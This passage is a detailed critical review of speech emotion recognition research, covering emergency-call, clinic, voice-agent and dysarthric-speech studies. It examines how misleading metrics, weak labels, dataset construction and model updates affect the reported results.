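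| Both | 82.4% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 87.9% | 79.4% |

The words helped most with recognizing anger. But two people had typed the transcripts by hand, and a live service would depend on automatic transcription, which makes mistakes, especially when a frightened person is talking over a bad line. The team left testing with automatic transcripts for later.

The 30-point rise from 45.6% in 2021 to 75.4% cannot be credited to pretraining alone, because the test also changed. Some of the gain surely comes from pretraining, since the new audio model was more than a thousand times larger and had processed far more French. But the researchers now used 4,224 segments, 1,056 from each class, and chose ones on which the annotators had agreed. Choosing segments this way made the test easier by removing doubtful cases.

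They also had too few angry callers, so they added annoyed or impatient agents to the class. If callers produced only 417 segments labelled simply as anger, as in the 2023 count, at least 639 of the 1,056 angry examples must come from agents. The other three classes seem to contain only callers. A model could therefore raise its score for anger by learning to recognise agents, for example by a clearer line or a brisk professional manner. Ensuring that no speaker appears in both the training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because different agents' lines may sound much alike.

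The evidence on whether the model did so is mixed. Anger was not the audio model's easiest class, though it might have been if the shortcut were very effective. On the other hand, *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2023) reports that the audio model recognized 89.5% of angry segments that followed a fearful one, but only 58.7% of those that followed another angry one. Fear in these calls comes mostly from callers, so the next angry speaker may often be the agent. Separate scores for angry callers and angry agents would settle the question.

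Accuracy also depends heavily on which emotions are chosen. When sadness replaced anger, a pretrained audio model adapted to the calls was right only 56.7% of the time.

The multiscale study mainly tested whether a model does better when it also gets the speech before or after a segment. People use such context, and an agent who has heard a caller panic for a minute won't be fooled by one calm sentence. For transcripts, adding the same speaker's previous turn raised balanced accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7%. For audio, the best score was 76.2% with or without context. However, the team's computers limited the audio input to about 6.5 seconds, so the experiment could not test whether a longer stretch of the call would help.

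A quarter of the test segments were angry, but anger makes up 2.4% of callers' segments in the 2023 count, so none of these tests shows what share of alarms would be right in service. If the audio model kept its 71.6% recall and wrongly flagged one in ten of the other segments, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would raise 17 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 caller segments. About 15% of its alarms would then be right.

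### An actor-trained model in a dermatology clinic

*Speech Emotion Recognition Applied to Real-World Medical Consultation*, a study from Taipei, comes closer to testing transfer because it ran one trained model on both actors and clinic speech, all in Taiwan's Mandarin. Huang, Huang and colleagues trained a network on NNIME, a collection of improvised-sounding dialogues by 44 people with acting experience, aged 19 to 30. The network rated each sentence from 1 to 3 for activation (calm to excited) and for valence (negative to positive). They then ran it on 869 segments from 11 consultations at a hospital dermatology clinic. Random guessing among the three levels would be right a third of the time.

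| | Actors | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 59% | 24% |
| Valence | 58% | 58% |

The network classified speech into three levels of activation with an average recall of 61% on the actors, but only 24% in the clinic. A network that couldn't detect activation at all should score about 33%, the same as guessing, so the lower score suggests a consistent error. Huang and colleagues did find that the network rated highly activated speech too low.

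There are at least two ordinary explanations. The clinic recordings may have been quieter or more muffled. The team studied the voice because face masks had made it more important in consultations, and masks also muffle speech. Or the annotators may have adjusted to the setting, and given a 3 to a patient who was lively for a clinic but would have seemed subdued on a stage. In either case, the network might still rank the clinic's sentences in roughly the right order, which could be checked by correlating its ratings with the labels. If it does, a small set of labelled consultations would be enough to adjust the boundaries between its three levels, without training a new model.

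On the actors themselves, the network's average recall for valence was 30%, slightly worse than guessing, so the valence scores are not the perfect transfer they appear to be. The network scored 58% only because one valence level was so common. That level's frequency can be inferred from the reported precision, which is the share of a class's predictions that are right. The plain average of the three precisions was 0.33, so they add up to about 1. The average rose to 0.83 when the researchers weighted each precision by how often its level occurred. That is possible only if one level, presumably neutral, made up more than 80% of the test sentences. A program that always chose that level would therefore have scored over 80% on the actors, compared with the network's 58%.

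Most of the network's valence answers in the clinic were again neutral, and 58% were again correct. The network had not learned to recognise valence from the actors, so it had no such ability to carry over to patients. The results give little support to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that acted speech has potential for use with real consultations, though the activation score might still be fixable.

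The drop in activation may also be overstated. The paper gives the proportions of NNIME used for training, validation and testing, but not whether each actor stayed in one set. If the same voices were in more than one, the starting score of 59% is too high. The 869 clinic segments come from only 11 conversations, so one loud consultation could strongly affect the clinic score. The researchers also don't separate doctors from patients, so the 24% can't be read as a score on patients. Doctors' speech is the right test material for their purpose, since they want the software to make medical students aware of their own tone.

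### How a model that misses emotion can score 87%

Yeung and colleagues recorded their 65 utterances at the Shenzhen spine clinic in early 2026 and tested three open speech models on them: emotion2vec+, SenseVoice and FunASR. They probably tested only two, because SenseVoice and "FunASR" gave the same answer for every utterance, and FunASR is a toolkit for running speech models. It lists emotion2vec+ among its models, and a post by langgz in *All-in-one alternative* shows how to load SenseVoice through it. The study reports that all three models agreed on 91% of utterances, but this is probably agreement between two models.

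The largest emotion2vec+ model was fine-tuned on 42,526 hours of data, a quantity meant to overcome differences in language and recording conditions. If such models fail in a clinic, a shortage of recordings in general is unlikely to be the reason.

SenseVoice got 40 answers right, two more than a program that always answered "neutral" would have. With so few utterances, the 95% interval for its 61.5% accuracy runs from 49% to 73%, so that difference is too small to be meaningful. emotion2vec+ got 36 right, two fewer than the always-neutral program.

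The results for patients are worse than the overall figure suggests. The paper's table of participants shows 31 patients, 16 of them labelled neutral. SenseVoice labelled 16 patients correctly, and the paper's weighted scores fit only if these were the 16 neutral ones, so it missed the emotion of all 15 others. Its three correct answers of "happy" were all for relatives. The numbers in the running text differ, with 12 emotional patients instead of 15, but the model recognised none of their emotions either.

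Yet SenseVoice's average per-class accuracy was 87.2%, because that measure scores each of the six emotions as a separate yes-or-no question. For example, SenseVoice never predicted "angry", so it was counted as correct on anger for the 62 of 65 utterances that were not labelled angry.

There is a simple way to see how little this measure adds. Whenever a model picks the wrong emotion, it gets two of the six questions wrong, because it misses the true emotion and wrongly reports another. It gets the remaining four right. So:

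average per-class accuracy = 1 − 2 × (share of wrong answers) / (number of classes)

With six classes and 38.5% of answers wrong, the measure gives 87.2%. It is plain accuracy rescaled to a narrower range, so a model that chose the wrong emotion for every utterance would still score 66.7%.

Yeung and colleagues tried to correct for the imbalance by giving rare emotions more weight in the average. This made things worse, because the rarer an emotion is, the more credit a model gets for never mentioning it. The last column below follows from the number of utterances in each class:

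| Measure | emotion2vec+ | SenseVoice | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 55.4% | 61.5% | 58.5% |
| Average per-class accuracy | 85.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The same, weighted towards rare emotions | 90.6% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 24.2% | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Only balanced accuracy clearly ranks the constant answer last, and even on that measure, SenseVoice's lead comes entirely from three happy relatives. The researchers themselves warn that majority-class accuracy is misleading and that true negatives inflate the two highest measures.

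The term "unweighted accuracy" can also mislead readers, because papers use it for different measures. The 45.6% for the French calls is balanced accuracy, while the 61.5% from Shenzhen and the Taipei paper's "unweighted accuracy" are plain accuracy. Comparing the French and Shenzhen figures directly would suggest that off-the-shelf models did better in Shenzhen than a purpose-trained network did in France. Balanced accuracy in Shenzhen was 24.6%, where guessing gives 16.7%, compared with 45.6% for the French calls, where guessing gives 25%.

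Imbalance can also make a system look worse than it is. In their 2006 experiments on the emergency calls, Devillers and Vidrascu used tone of voice and sounds such as crying to distinguish fear, anger, relief and sadness. They reported about 60% correct, no better than always answering "fear", since 384 of their 640 test utterances were fearful. But the system's recall was 64% for fear, 58% for relief, 57% for sadness and 39% for anger. That averages 54.5%, compared with 25% for always answering "fear". For a service that wants to notice sad callers as well as frightened ones, the system was far more useful than its accuracy suggests.

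### Weak labels and excluded patients in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen labels are not very reliable. Up to six trained researchers judged each utterance, and Yeung and colleagues computed kappa separately for each one. The median was 0.23, which corresponds to a four-to-two vote. Six people form 15 pairs, and in a four-to-two vote seven of those pairs agree, or 46.7%. Assuming chance agreement of about 31%, which fits the paper's other values, kappa is (0.467 − 0.31) / 0.69, or about 0.23. So for half the utterances, the majority for the label that the models had to match was no clearer than four to two. All three "angry" utterances split four to two.

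Annotators agreed most on happiness, with an average kappa of 0.76, and barely more than chance on fear (0.08) and surprise (0.01). With so little agreement on fear, it is often hard to say that a model was wrong when it fails to identify a speaker labeled "fearful". For the 14 utterances where kappa was negative, a clinician decided the label.

Still, bad labels don't account for most of the failure. If they did, SenseVoice should have done much better on the 39 utterances with a kappa of at least 0.2. It scored 64.1% on them, while always answering "neutral" would have scored 59.0%. The annotators broadly agreed on an emotion other than neutral for 16 of these utterances, and SenseVoice identified only the three happy ones.

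How the team prepared the audio may matter more. The clinician wore the microphone, so the clinician's voice was presumably the loudest. To preserve context, the team also kept the clinician's reply with each patient's or relative's utterance, and they seem to have passed both to the models. A calm clinician could easily push a model towards "neutral" when the patient was upset. Rerunning the models with the clinician's voice removed would be a simple way to check this. The team also applied noise reduction, which they acknowledge can erase subtle cues in a voice.

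The labelling scheme could hide distress too. Annotators qualified by passing a test based on two collections of Mandarin emotional speech, at least one of them acted, and then chose among six basic emotions. The researchers admit that worry and the flat tone of someone in pain don't fit these categories well. An annotator who has practised on an actor's sadness may well label a weary patient neutral, and a model that predicts neutral is then scored as correct. Asking patients after the consultation how they had felt would have provided a label that doesn't depend on how much they sounded like an actor.

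SenseVoice missed every emotional patient, even though the test was probably easier than routine use would be. The utterances lasted between 5 and 50 seconds and averaged nearly 18, while most patient turns in the voice-agent calls were one or two words long. The team also excluded people with speech impairments, severe cognitive impairment or psychological illness. This is understandable in a pilot study because it removes some obvious reasons for a model to fail. But staff may find these people's distress the hardest to recognise, and their voices are the most likely to differ from an actor's.

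## Patient frustration in calls from a clinical voice agent

People often answer an automated caller's questions with just "yes" or "no", and acted dialogues contain few answers like that. A November 2026 study of such calls by Michael and colleagues found that the length of an answer strongly affected whether software could detect the speaker's frustration.

Five of the seven researchers work for Ufonia, the company that makes the voice agent, Dora. In an earlier study that Oxford University Hospitals (2024) helped run, Dora phoned more than 200 patients after cataract surgery, asked them questions and picked out answers that a clinician should review.

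The agent first transcribes what a patient says, which loses the tone of voice. A language model then writes a reply based on the text, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The researchers wanted to know whether software given only the transcript can detect frustrated patients, and whether software given the recording does better.

### The calls and the models

The researchers searched more than 2,000 eye-care calls for low satisfaction ratings and for patients who said they didn't want to speak to an automated clinician. Three annotators labelled all 224 patient turns in six of these calls, and 205 turns got a clear label. The researchers kept all 75 frustrated turns and 75 of the 130 others, so guessing would score 50%. They compared these with the 150 length-matched turns from IEMOCAP, and later added 24 more patient calls:

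| | Six calls | 24 added calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns used | 150 | 564 |
| Frustrated | 75 (50%, by design) | 65 (11.5%) |
| Annotators | three | one |
| Transcripts | checked | uncorrected software output |

The way the researchers chose the calls inflates the amount of frustration and may also favour one kind. Someone who resents talking to a machine may answer curtly, while someone upset about a long wait may talk at length. Frustration in other services may therefore be less concentrated in short answers. The labels also record what listeners heard, because nobody asked the patients how they felt at each point in the call.

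The recordings are private, so outsiders can't check the findings. The main result reflects poorly on Ufonia's own transcript-based design, so there is little reason to suspect the company shaped it to promote its current product. But the result comes from one company's agent, in one language and one health system.

The researchers tested three models on both the actors and the patients: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that anyone can download. They tested two more on patients only, Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and Voxtral Mini, another small open model. Each model received either the recording or the transcript of a single turn. The researchers prompted it to use tone, pacing, pauses and pitch when it received a recording, and the words alone when it received a transcript. Because a model sometimes gave different answers to the same input,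 they ran every test three times and took the majority answer.

### What could explain the eight-point gap

Balanced accuracy was 8.1 points lower on average for patients than for actors. All three models did worse on patients, whether given recordings or transcripts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 8.1 percentage points both with recordings (from 79.4% to 71.3%) and with transcripts (from 74.8% to 66.7%). Because transcripts contain no sound, older voices or poor phone lines can't be the whole explanation. This fits the telephone test, in which simulated line quality barely changed the scores on 90 of the acted turns.

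Patients may put less of their frustration into words than actors do. An actor playing an airline customer who has lost a bag will probably complain about it. One patient, asked about a wait of six to eight weeks, replied, "Eight weeks doesn't feel it is a long time." The annotators heard frustration, but both Gemini 2.5 models labelled the transcript as not frustrated.

Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers matched the turns. They matched turn lengths fairly well, but they didn't match how many turns of each length showed frustration, although they recommend doing so.

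| Words in the turn | Patients: frustrated / not | Actors: frustrated / not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 / 26 | 18 / 23 |
| 2–10 | 30 / 38 | 23 / 36 |
| 11 or more | 24 / 11 | 35 / 15 |

In both sets, long turns were more often frustrated than short ones, but the actors had more long turns. A program that flagged every turn of more than ten words and ignored everything else would catch 35 of the actors' 76 frustrated turns and correctly clear 59 of the other 74, for a balanced accuracy of 62.9%. On the patients, it would catch 24 of 75 frustrated turns and clear 64 of the other 75, for 58.7%. Its score would drop by about four points even though it uses no information about how people express emotion.

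The language models seem to use length in a similar way when they read transcripts. The true share of frustrated patient turns varied by 39 percentage points between length groups, while the share that the models labelled frustrated varied by 51 to 88 points. Up to about half of the eight-point gap could therefore come from how the two sets were built.

Length is also a useful baseline. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the number of words in a turn, and it scored 58.0% on the six calls and 57.3% on all 30. A score no higher than these is no evidence that a system uses the voice, or even the meaning of the words. Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, given recordings from the 30 calls, scored 55.1% and 54.4%.

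The interval around the gap, 0.8 to 15.6 points, is probably too narrow as well. It treats the 150 patient turns as independent, but they come from only six calls, and accuracy varied widely from call to call. The researchers also calculated intervals by resampling whole calls for their comparisons of recordings with transcripts. Doing the same for the gap between actors and patients could easily give an interval that includes zero.

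Several differences between the patients and the actors remain untested. The patients were probably much older, since the average age in a Dutch trial of Dora, *Optimization of the post cataract patient journey*, was 72. The patients were also answering medical questions from a machine, while the actors were talking to each other. Recording actors as they answer the agent's questions would help separate the effects of these differences from the effect of acting.

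### Why one-word answers defeat a transcript

Most patient turns in these calls are one or two words long. The six calls included 21 frustrated turns of a single word, and using transcripts, the three original models each detected the same two. Across all 30 calls, the five models each detected three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns.

Most such turns contain too little text to judge. One patient said "No." when asked about pain, and the annotators heard no frustration. Eighteen turns later, as the agent began to recite a summary, the patient said "No." again and sounded frustrated. A program that reads each turn separately cannot distinguish the two answers.

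When in doubt, "not frustrated" is the safer guess, because only 6.7% of the one-word turns in the 24 added calls were frustrated.

One of the two successes still depended partly on the voice. Both Gemini 2.5 models cited the exclamation mark in the transcript's "No!" as a sign of frustration, but different transcription software might have written a full stop.

The models fail in the same way on actors' turns that are equally short. The three models detected two, two and four of the acted set's 18 frustrated one-word turns from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy on one-word transcripts was 51.2% for actors and 54.8% for patients, both close to guessing.

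Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 2 of the 21 frustrated one-word patient turns and 34 of the 54 longer ones, for an overall recall of 48%. IEMOCAP scores mostly don't reflect this weakness because only 6.5% of the dataset's turns are a single word. If one-word turns had made up 6.5% of the frustrated patient turns instead of 28%, recall would have been 59%, assuming the same success rate at each length.

Some other collections leave out short turns on purpose. The podcast recordings used in *Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (2018) last between 2.75 and 11 seconds, and the selection process also drops telephone-quality audio. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) describes a collection that excludes anything under three seconds because it might contain too little information about emotion. These exclusions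 are reasonable for clean training data, but the typical one-word answer in Ufonia's calls lasts half a second, so neither collection can be used to test how a system would handle it.

*Attentive Convolutional Neural Network based Speech Emotion Recognition* (2017) found that shortening the audio reduced accuracy by only 3.4% for improvised speech and 7.5% for scripted speech. Patients' short answers may be harder to classify, because the opening of an actor's longer sentence may be more expressive than a patient's complete answer of "yes".

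Short turns aren't always harder to classify. *VowelPrompt* (2026) reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on MELD, a benchmark made from the television comedy *Friends*. Given only transcripts, the model scored 67% on lines shorter than a second and 54% on lines longer than three seconds. Short lines in a comedy may often be exclamations that make the emotion obvious. But in the six patient calls, 20% of the turns were just "yes", "no" or "okay", compared with 1.4% in IEMOCAP. The difficulty probably comes more from answers to yes-or-no questions than from shortness itself.

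A live service may do worse still, because speech recognition makes more mistakes on short turns. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), an older speech recogniser had a word error rate of 46% on IEMOCAP turns of up to ten words, and 25% on turns of 30 words or more. Transcription errors don't explain the failure on Ufonia's six calls, because the researchers had checked those transcripts.

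### How much the rest of the conversation helps

All three annotators gave the same label to 75% of one-word patient turns and 79% of turns with more than ten words. The researchers conclude that short turns aren't inherently harder to label. But the annotators could listen to the surrounding turns, while the models received one turn at a time. Hearing a patient get frustrated a few seconds later may make an earlier "no" easier to label.

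The researchers therefore gave the models some context. Including up to six of the patient's previous turns improved the transcript results by about two points. Including what the agent had just said let the models catch three to five of the 21 frustrated one-word turns from the transcript, up from two.

That small improvement may understate the value of context, because 12 of the 21 turns come from a single call. Of the nine turns from other calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected none from the patient's words alone and four when it also had the agent's words. Nine turns are too few for a reliable estimate.

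The models also never received both sides of the whole conversation, which a deployed agent would have. A patient's third "no" to the same question is easier to interpret alongside the first two. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, examines how patients respond to the agent's turns in Ufonia's post-cataract calls. A frustration detector could use the same kind of evidence, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the patient or repeated itself.

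### Recordings and the instruction to listen

If the transcript leaves out the tone of voice, an obvious repair is to give the model the recording. Whether this helped depended on the model and the prompt. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy each model gained or lost on the 30 calls when it received recordings instead of transcripts:

| Model | Told to attend to the voice | Same prompt for both inputs |
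|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −3.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −8.6 | −5.7 |
| Voxtral Mini | −10.6 | −1.2 |

The two Gemini 2.5 models gained 3.0 points on average, with an interval from −1.0 to 7.5, so the gain may be due to chance. When the prompt didn't mention the voice, no model showed a clear difference. Research on role-played patient speech, such as the CBT-Audio collection of therapy sessions, also found that recordings can add something to transcripts.

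The instruction to attend to the voice made a much larger difference on one-word turns. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 in which the patient was frustrated, compared with four without it. But with the instruction it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns in which the patient was not frustrated.

On the 24 added calls, which have a more natural mix of turns, it flagged 77 one-word turns, and the patient was frustrated in only ten of them (13%). This is better than picking turns at random, which would be right 6.7% of the time, but staff would soon learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

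One call also inflates its results on the six calls. It caught 13 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns, but 11 of those 13 were in a single call that had 12 such turns. In the other five calls, it caught two of nine.

Recordings also changed how many turns staff could safely skip. The researchers counted a turn as confidently cleared if neither Gemini 2.5 model labelled it frustrated in any of its three runs. Across the 30 calls, 13.0% of the turns cleared from transcripts were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% of those cleared from recordings. The interval for this difference, 2.2 to 10.4 points, excludes zero. For the 24 added calls alone, the figures were:

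| | Transcript | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Turns cleared | 491 | 288 |
| Frustrated turns wrongly cleared | 42 | 15 |
| Turns left to review | 73 | 276 |
| Frustrated turns among those left to review | 23 | 50 |

If staff reviewed every turn that the models hadn't cleared, recordings would let them find about twice as many frustrated turns, but they would have to check nearly four times as many turns in total. A service could reduce the work by reviewing whole calls instead of turns, though the study doesn't report how many calls that would be.

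Other experiments suggest that these models can detect a tone of voice and still not use it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four live voice systems with synthetic speech. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call every time, yet when asked directly, three of them could reliably tell that the same voice sounded distressed.

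Telling the systems to pay attention helped only in some cases, and sometimes it only made them more cautious. In a scenario about a bank transfer, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 raised an alarm in three of five runs when the caller sounded frightened and in three of five when the caller sounded calm. Tests of such a prompt should therefore count false alarms as well as correct ones.

Sometimes the model can't read emotion from the voice very well. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on mostly acted recordings in which the words were neutral and only the voice expressed an emotion. The model was right 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It struggles even with actors who are trying to sound angry or sad, so it is not surprising that it often fails to recognize the emotion in a patient's half-second answer.

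The models' written explanations can be wrong about what the patient said, so they aren't evidence that the models processed the audio accurately. In one of Ufonia's recordings, a frustrated patient said "No", but Gemini 2.5 Flash described the neutral tone of the word "Yeah". In another, the patient also said "No", but the model described a calm "Hello". A clinician who read these explanations without hearing the recordings would have no reason to doubt them.

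### A newer model that did worse with recordings

Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on September 2, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page. With transcripts of the 30 calls, it scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.4% and 66.6%). With recordings, it detected only four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash detected nine and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 23. Testing the new model only on transcripts would not have revealed its weaker performance on recordings.

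The prompt may be part of the reason. On the six calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash, given recordings, scored 64.0% when the prompt included an instruction to pay attention to the voice and 66.7% with the plain prompt. The instruction helped the older models but seems to have hurt this one. A different instruction might work better, but the researchers didn't look for one.

Services can't always avoid the change by keeping the old model. Google Cloud's *model versions* page listed the retirement date for both Gemini 2.5 models as "not before October 16, 2026", but some customers had to move sooner. The voice-agent company Retell AI had already switched its customers' agents to Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to a reply in its forum thread *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, which added that customers might need to adjust their prompts. A clinic in that position could end up with a less accurate frustration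 detector without changing anything itself.

To notice such a loss, a clinic needs a fixed set of its own labelled recordings, including plenty of one-word answers, to rerun whenever the model or the prompt changes. An overall score isn't enough, because good results on long turns can hide failures on short ones. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models, between November 10 and 18 according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The researchers tested none of them, so it isn't known whether they make better use of the patient's voice.

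### Classifiers trained on actors and on patients

A classifier trained on audio uses the sound without being instructed to. Traditional classifiers measure features such as pitch and loudness, which are hard to measure in half a second of speech. The researchers tested the reliability of 88 standard measurements by checking whether many short pieces of the same longer turn gave similar values. On half-second pieces of the patient calls, none of the 88 reached 0.70 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect.

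They therefore used WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Much as Hallmen and colleagues did for faces, they kept the model fixed and trained small classifiers on its output, first with 1,810 acted turns from IEMOCAP. These classifiers scored 6.1 to 11.3 points lower on the six patient calls than on actors.

However, the researchers had split the training and test sets only by dialogue. IEMOCAP has just ten actors, so the same voices were almost certainly in both sets. When the researchers held out whole recording sessions instead, to test the classifiers on new actors, the drop shrank to between 1.3 and 4.0 points, no more than the word-count classifier lost. Familiar voices probably account for only part of this change, because scores on the patients rose too.

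The best actor-trained classifier scored 74.0% on the six patient calls and caught an average of 14 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns. On the 24 added calls, it scored 62.8% and caught an average of 7.8 of 18, so the first result is not strong evidence that training on actors can work for patients. When the researchers used other patient calls to choose how readily it should flag a turn, it caught an average of only 3.8.

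The classifier's score fell 4 points from actors to the first six patient calls, and another 11 points from those patients to a second group who used the same service. The second drop may come partly from the single annotator, whose labels nobody checked, and partly from the different selection of turns. The drop still shows that a test on six calls can be misleading, even when the speakers are real patients.

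Training on patient calls did not solve the problem. The researchers divided the 30 calls into five groups, keeping each patient in a single group, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The better of two classifiers scored 71.6% overall, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash with recordings. But on the 24 added calls it scored only 63.0%, nearly identical to the actor-trained classifier's score, and detected none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in those calls.

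Patient recordings may still be better than acted ones for training. Each patient-trained classifier learned from only about 570 turns, roughly 110 of them frustrated. More data might well help, since increasing the number of acted training turns from 150 to 1,810 raised one classifier's score on patients from 56.7% to 68.0%.

The classifier may also have failed on one-word turns because most of the training turns were not frustrated. A classifier trained on such data tends to flag too few turns unless its developers correct for the imbalance. The researchers could check this by testing whether it gave frustrated one-word turns higher scores than calm ones. If it did, lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed turns but cause more false alarms.

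## Voices altered by neurological disease

Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cerebral palsy can change the pitch, loudness and rhythm from which software infers emotion. A one-word answer may contain too little sound for a classifier to use, but these changes can pose a problem even when a patient talks for as long as anyone else.

### How disease can make a voice sound emotional

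All three conditions can cause dysarthria, a speech disorder in which the muscles used for speaking are weak or poorly coordinated. Alhinti, Cunningham and Christensen (2023) explain in *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)* that pitch and loudness often vary less than in typical speech. Words can also be hard to understand.

People with Parkinson's disease tend to speak more quietly, with a narrower pitch range and slurred words. More than 80% of patients have speech problems like these, according to *Leveraging Deep Learning for Fine-Grained Categorization of Parkinson's Disease Progression Levels* (2024). ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* (Garbey, Lesport and colleagues, 2026) describes some patients' voices as tense and strained, and others' as weak, rough and unstable. Cerebral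 palsy comes from damage to the developing brain and often leaves muscles stiff. In recordings for DEED, a woman with severe dysarthria from cerebral palsy took 11.6 seconds on average to read a short sentence, while typical speakers took 2.2 seconds.

Several of these changes are also signs of emotion. The annotation guidelines for *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describe sad speech as low, quiet and slow, with little variation in pitch. Someone with Parkinson's disease may read out a shopping list in much the same way. Sechidis, Fusaroli and colleagues (2021) note in *A machine learning perspective on the emotional content of Parkinsonian speech* that human listeners often hear Parkinson's speech as sad. ALS is easier to confuse with anxiety, because either can raise the pitch of a voice or make it unstable.

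Suppose, with invented numbers, that typical speakers' pitch varies by four semitones when they feel neutral and by two when they are sad. A model trained on their speech might learn to label anything below three semitones as sad. If a patient's pitch varies by two semitones when neutral and by one when sad, the model will label both as sad. A friend would still hear the patient's sadness in the drop from two to one, but a model that processes each recording separately cannot compare it with the patient's usual voice.

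### Neutral sentences as a test

Researchers would normally test for this mistake by comparing a model's answers with emotion labels, but few labelled recordings of people with dysarthria exist. In *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech*, Narain, Romana and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, instead used recordings of people reading out sentences and voice-assistant commands. Someone asking a phone to turn down the volume has little reason to sound sad, so the team could treat "sad" as an error. They listened to samples and judged them overwhelmingly neutral, but nobody formally labelled the emotions in the recordings.

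The recordings came from the Speech Accessibility Project, a public collection of atypical speech. The team used 11,184 samples from 434 people, of whom 284 had Parkinson's disease, 78 had cerebral palsy and 53 had ALS. Most of the other 19 had Down syndrome. The samples were split about evenly between read sentences, commands and spontaneous answers to questions on topics such as favourite books. Speech-language pathologists had rated each sample from 1 to 7 for intelligibility, harshness and monopitch (a voice that stays close to one pitch).

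The team tested four models. Odyssey is a version of WavLM, the speech model used in the voice-agent study, that its developers fine-tuned on podcasts. Emotion2vec (a relative of the models tested in Shenzhen) and SpeechBrain both learned their emotion categories from IEMOCAP's actors. The team asked the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio-preview, to name the speaker's emotion. They also ran the models on typical voices, using read sentences from the Common Voice collection, voice commands from another public collection, and telephone conversations from Switchboard.

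Odyssey labelled about three quarters of the patients' read sentences as sad, compared with 4% of the sentences from Common Voice. It was trained on podcasts, so acted training data can't explain the error. A model trained on spontaneous speech can still make this error if all the speakers in its training data have typical voices.

GPT-4o made this mistake much less often. It labelled 17% of the less intelligible sentences and 3% of the more intelligible ones as sad, compared with 1% in Common Voice. But it labelled only about half of the patients' sentences as neutral, compared with 91% in Common Voice. The voices may not account for the whole difference, because GPT-4o can use the words as well as the voice, and the patients and Common Voice speakers read different sentences.

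The figures for SpeechBrain on read speech are unreliable. In the paper's table, its percentages for sentences and commands are identical to emotion2vec's. The differences between groups listed for emotion2vec match those percentages, but the ones listed for SpeechBrain don't, so someone probably pasted emotion2vec's results into SpeechBrain's columns. In the results for spontaneous speech, which don't have this fault, SpeechBrain labelled 58% of the less intelligible samples as happy, compared with 29% of the more intelligible ones. A patient's altered voice can therefore lead different models to detect opposite emotions.

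### Milder and more severe speech

The team also split the patients' recordings into milder and more severe groups on each of the three ratings. Odyssey labelled these shares of the recordings as sad:

| Rated feature | Sentences, milder | Sentences, more severe | Commands, milder | Commands, more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor intelligibility | 74% | 82% | 49% | 69% |
| Harshness | 75% | 79% | 50% | 70% |
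| Monopitch | 72% | 86% | 48% | 76% |

These differences are much smaller than the gap between the patients and Common Voice, but they are better evidence that the altered voice causes the error. The patients' sentences lasted 9.0 seconds on average, and those from Common Voice lasted 4.7. The speakers also read different texts and probably used different microphones, and the patients were probably older. Any of these could push a model towards "sad". Within the patient collection, everyone was recorded for the same project and did the same kinds of task, so most of these explanations are less likely.

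The Common Voice figure may also be unreliable because the table gives Odyssey the same results for Common Voice and for the typical voice commands: 90% neutral, 4% sad and 1% happy. The match may be a coincidence or another copying error. The comparison between milder and more severe speech doesn't depend on either row.

But that comparison leaves most of the gap unexplained. Even in the milder groups, Odyssey labelled 72% to 75% of the sentences as sad. Narain and colleagues conclude that models mistake even slight voice changes for emotion. They may be right, but something else about the recordings could have the same effect. Recording healthy people of the same age with the same equipment and sentences would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the well-supported effect of severity on Odyssey is 4 to 14 percentage points for sentences and 20 to 28 for commands.

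The smallest of these differences, for harshness in read sentences, could be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every recording as independent even though each person supplied an average of about 26. The three ratings also overlap, since a patient with a flat voice may be hard to understand. The groups may contain different mixes of diagnoses.

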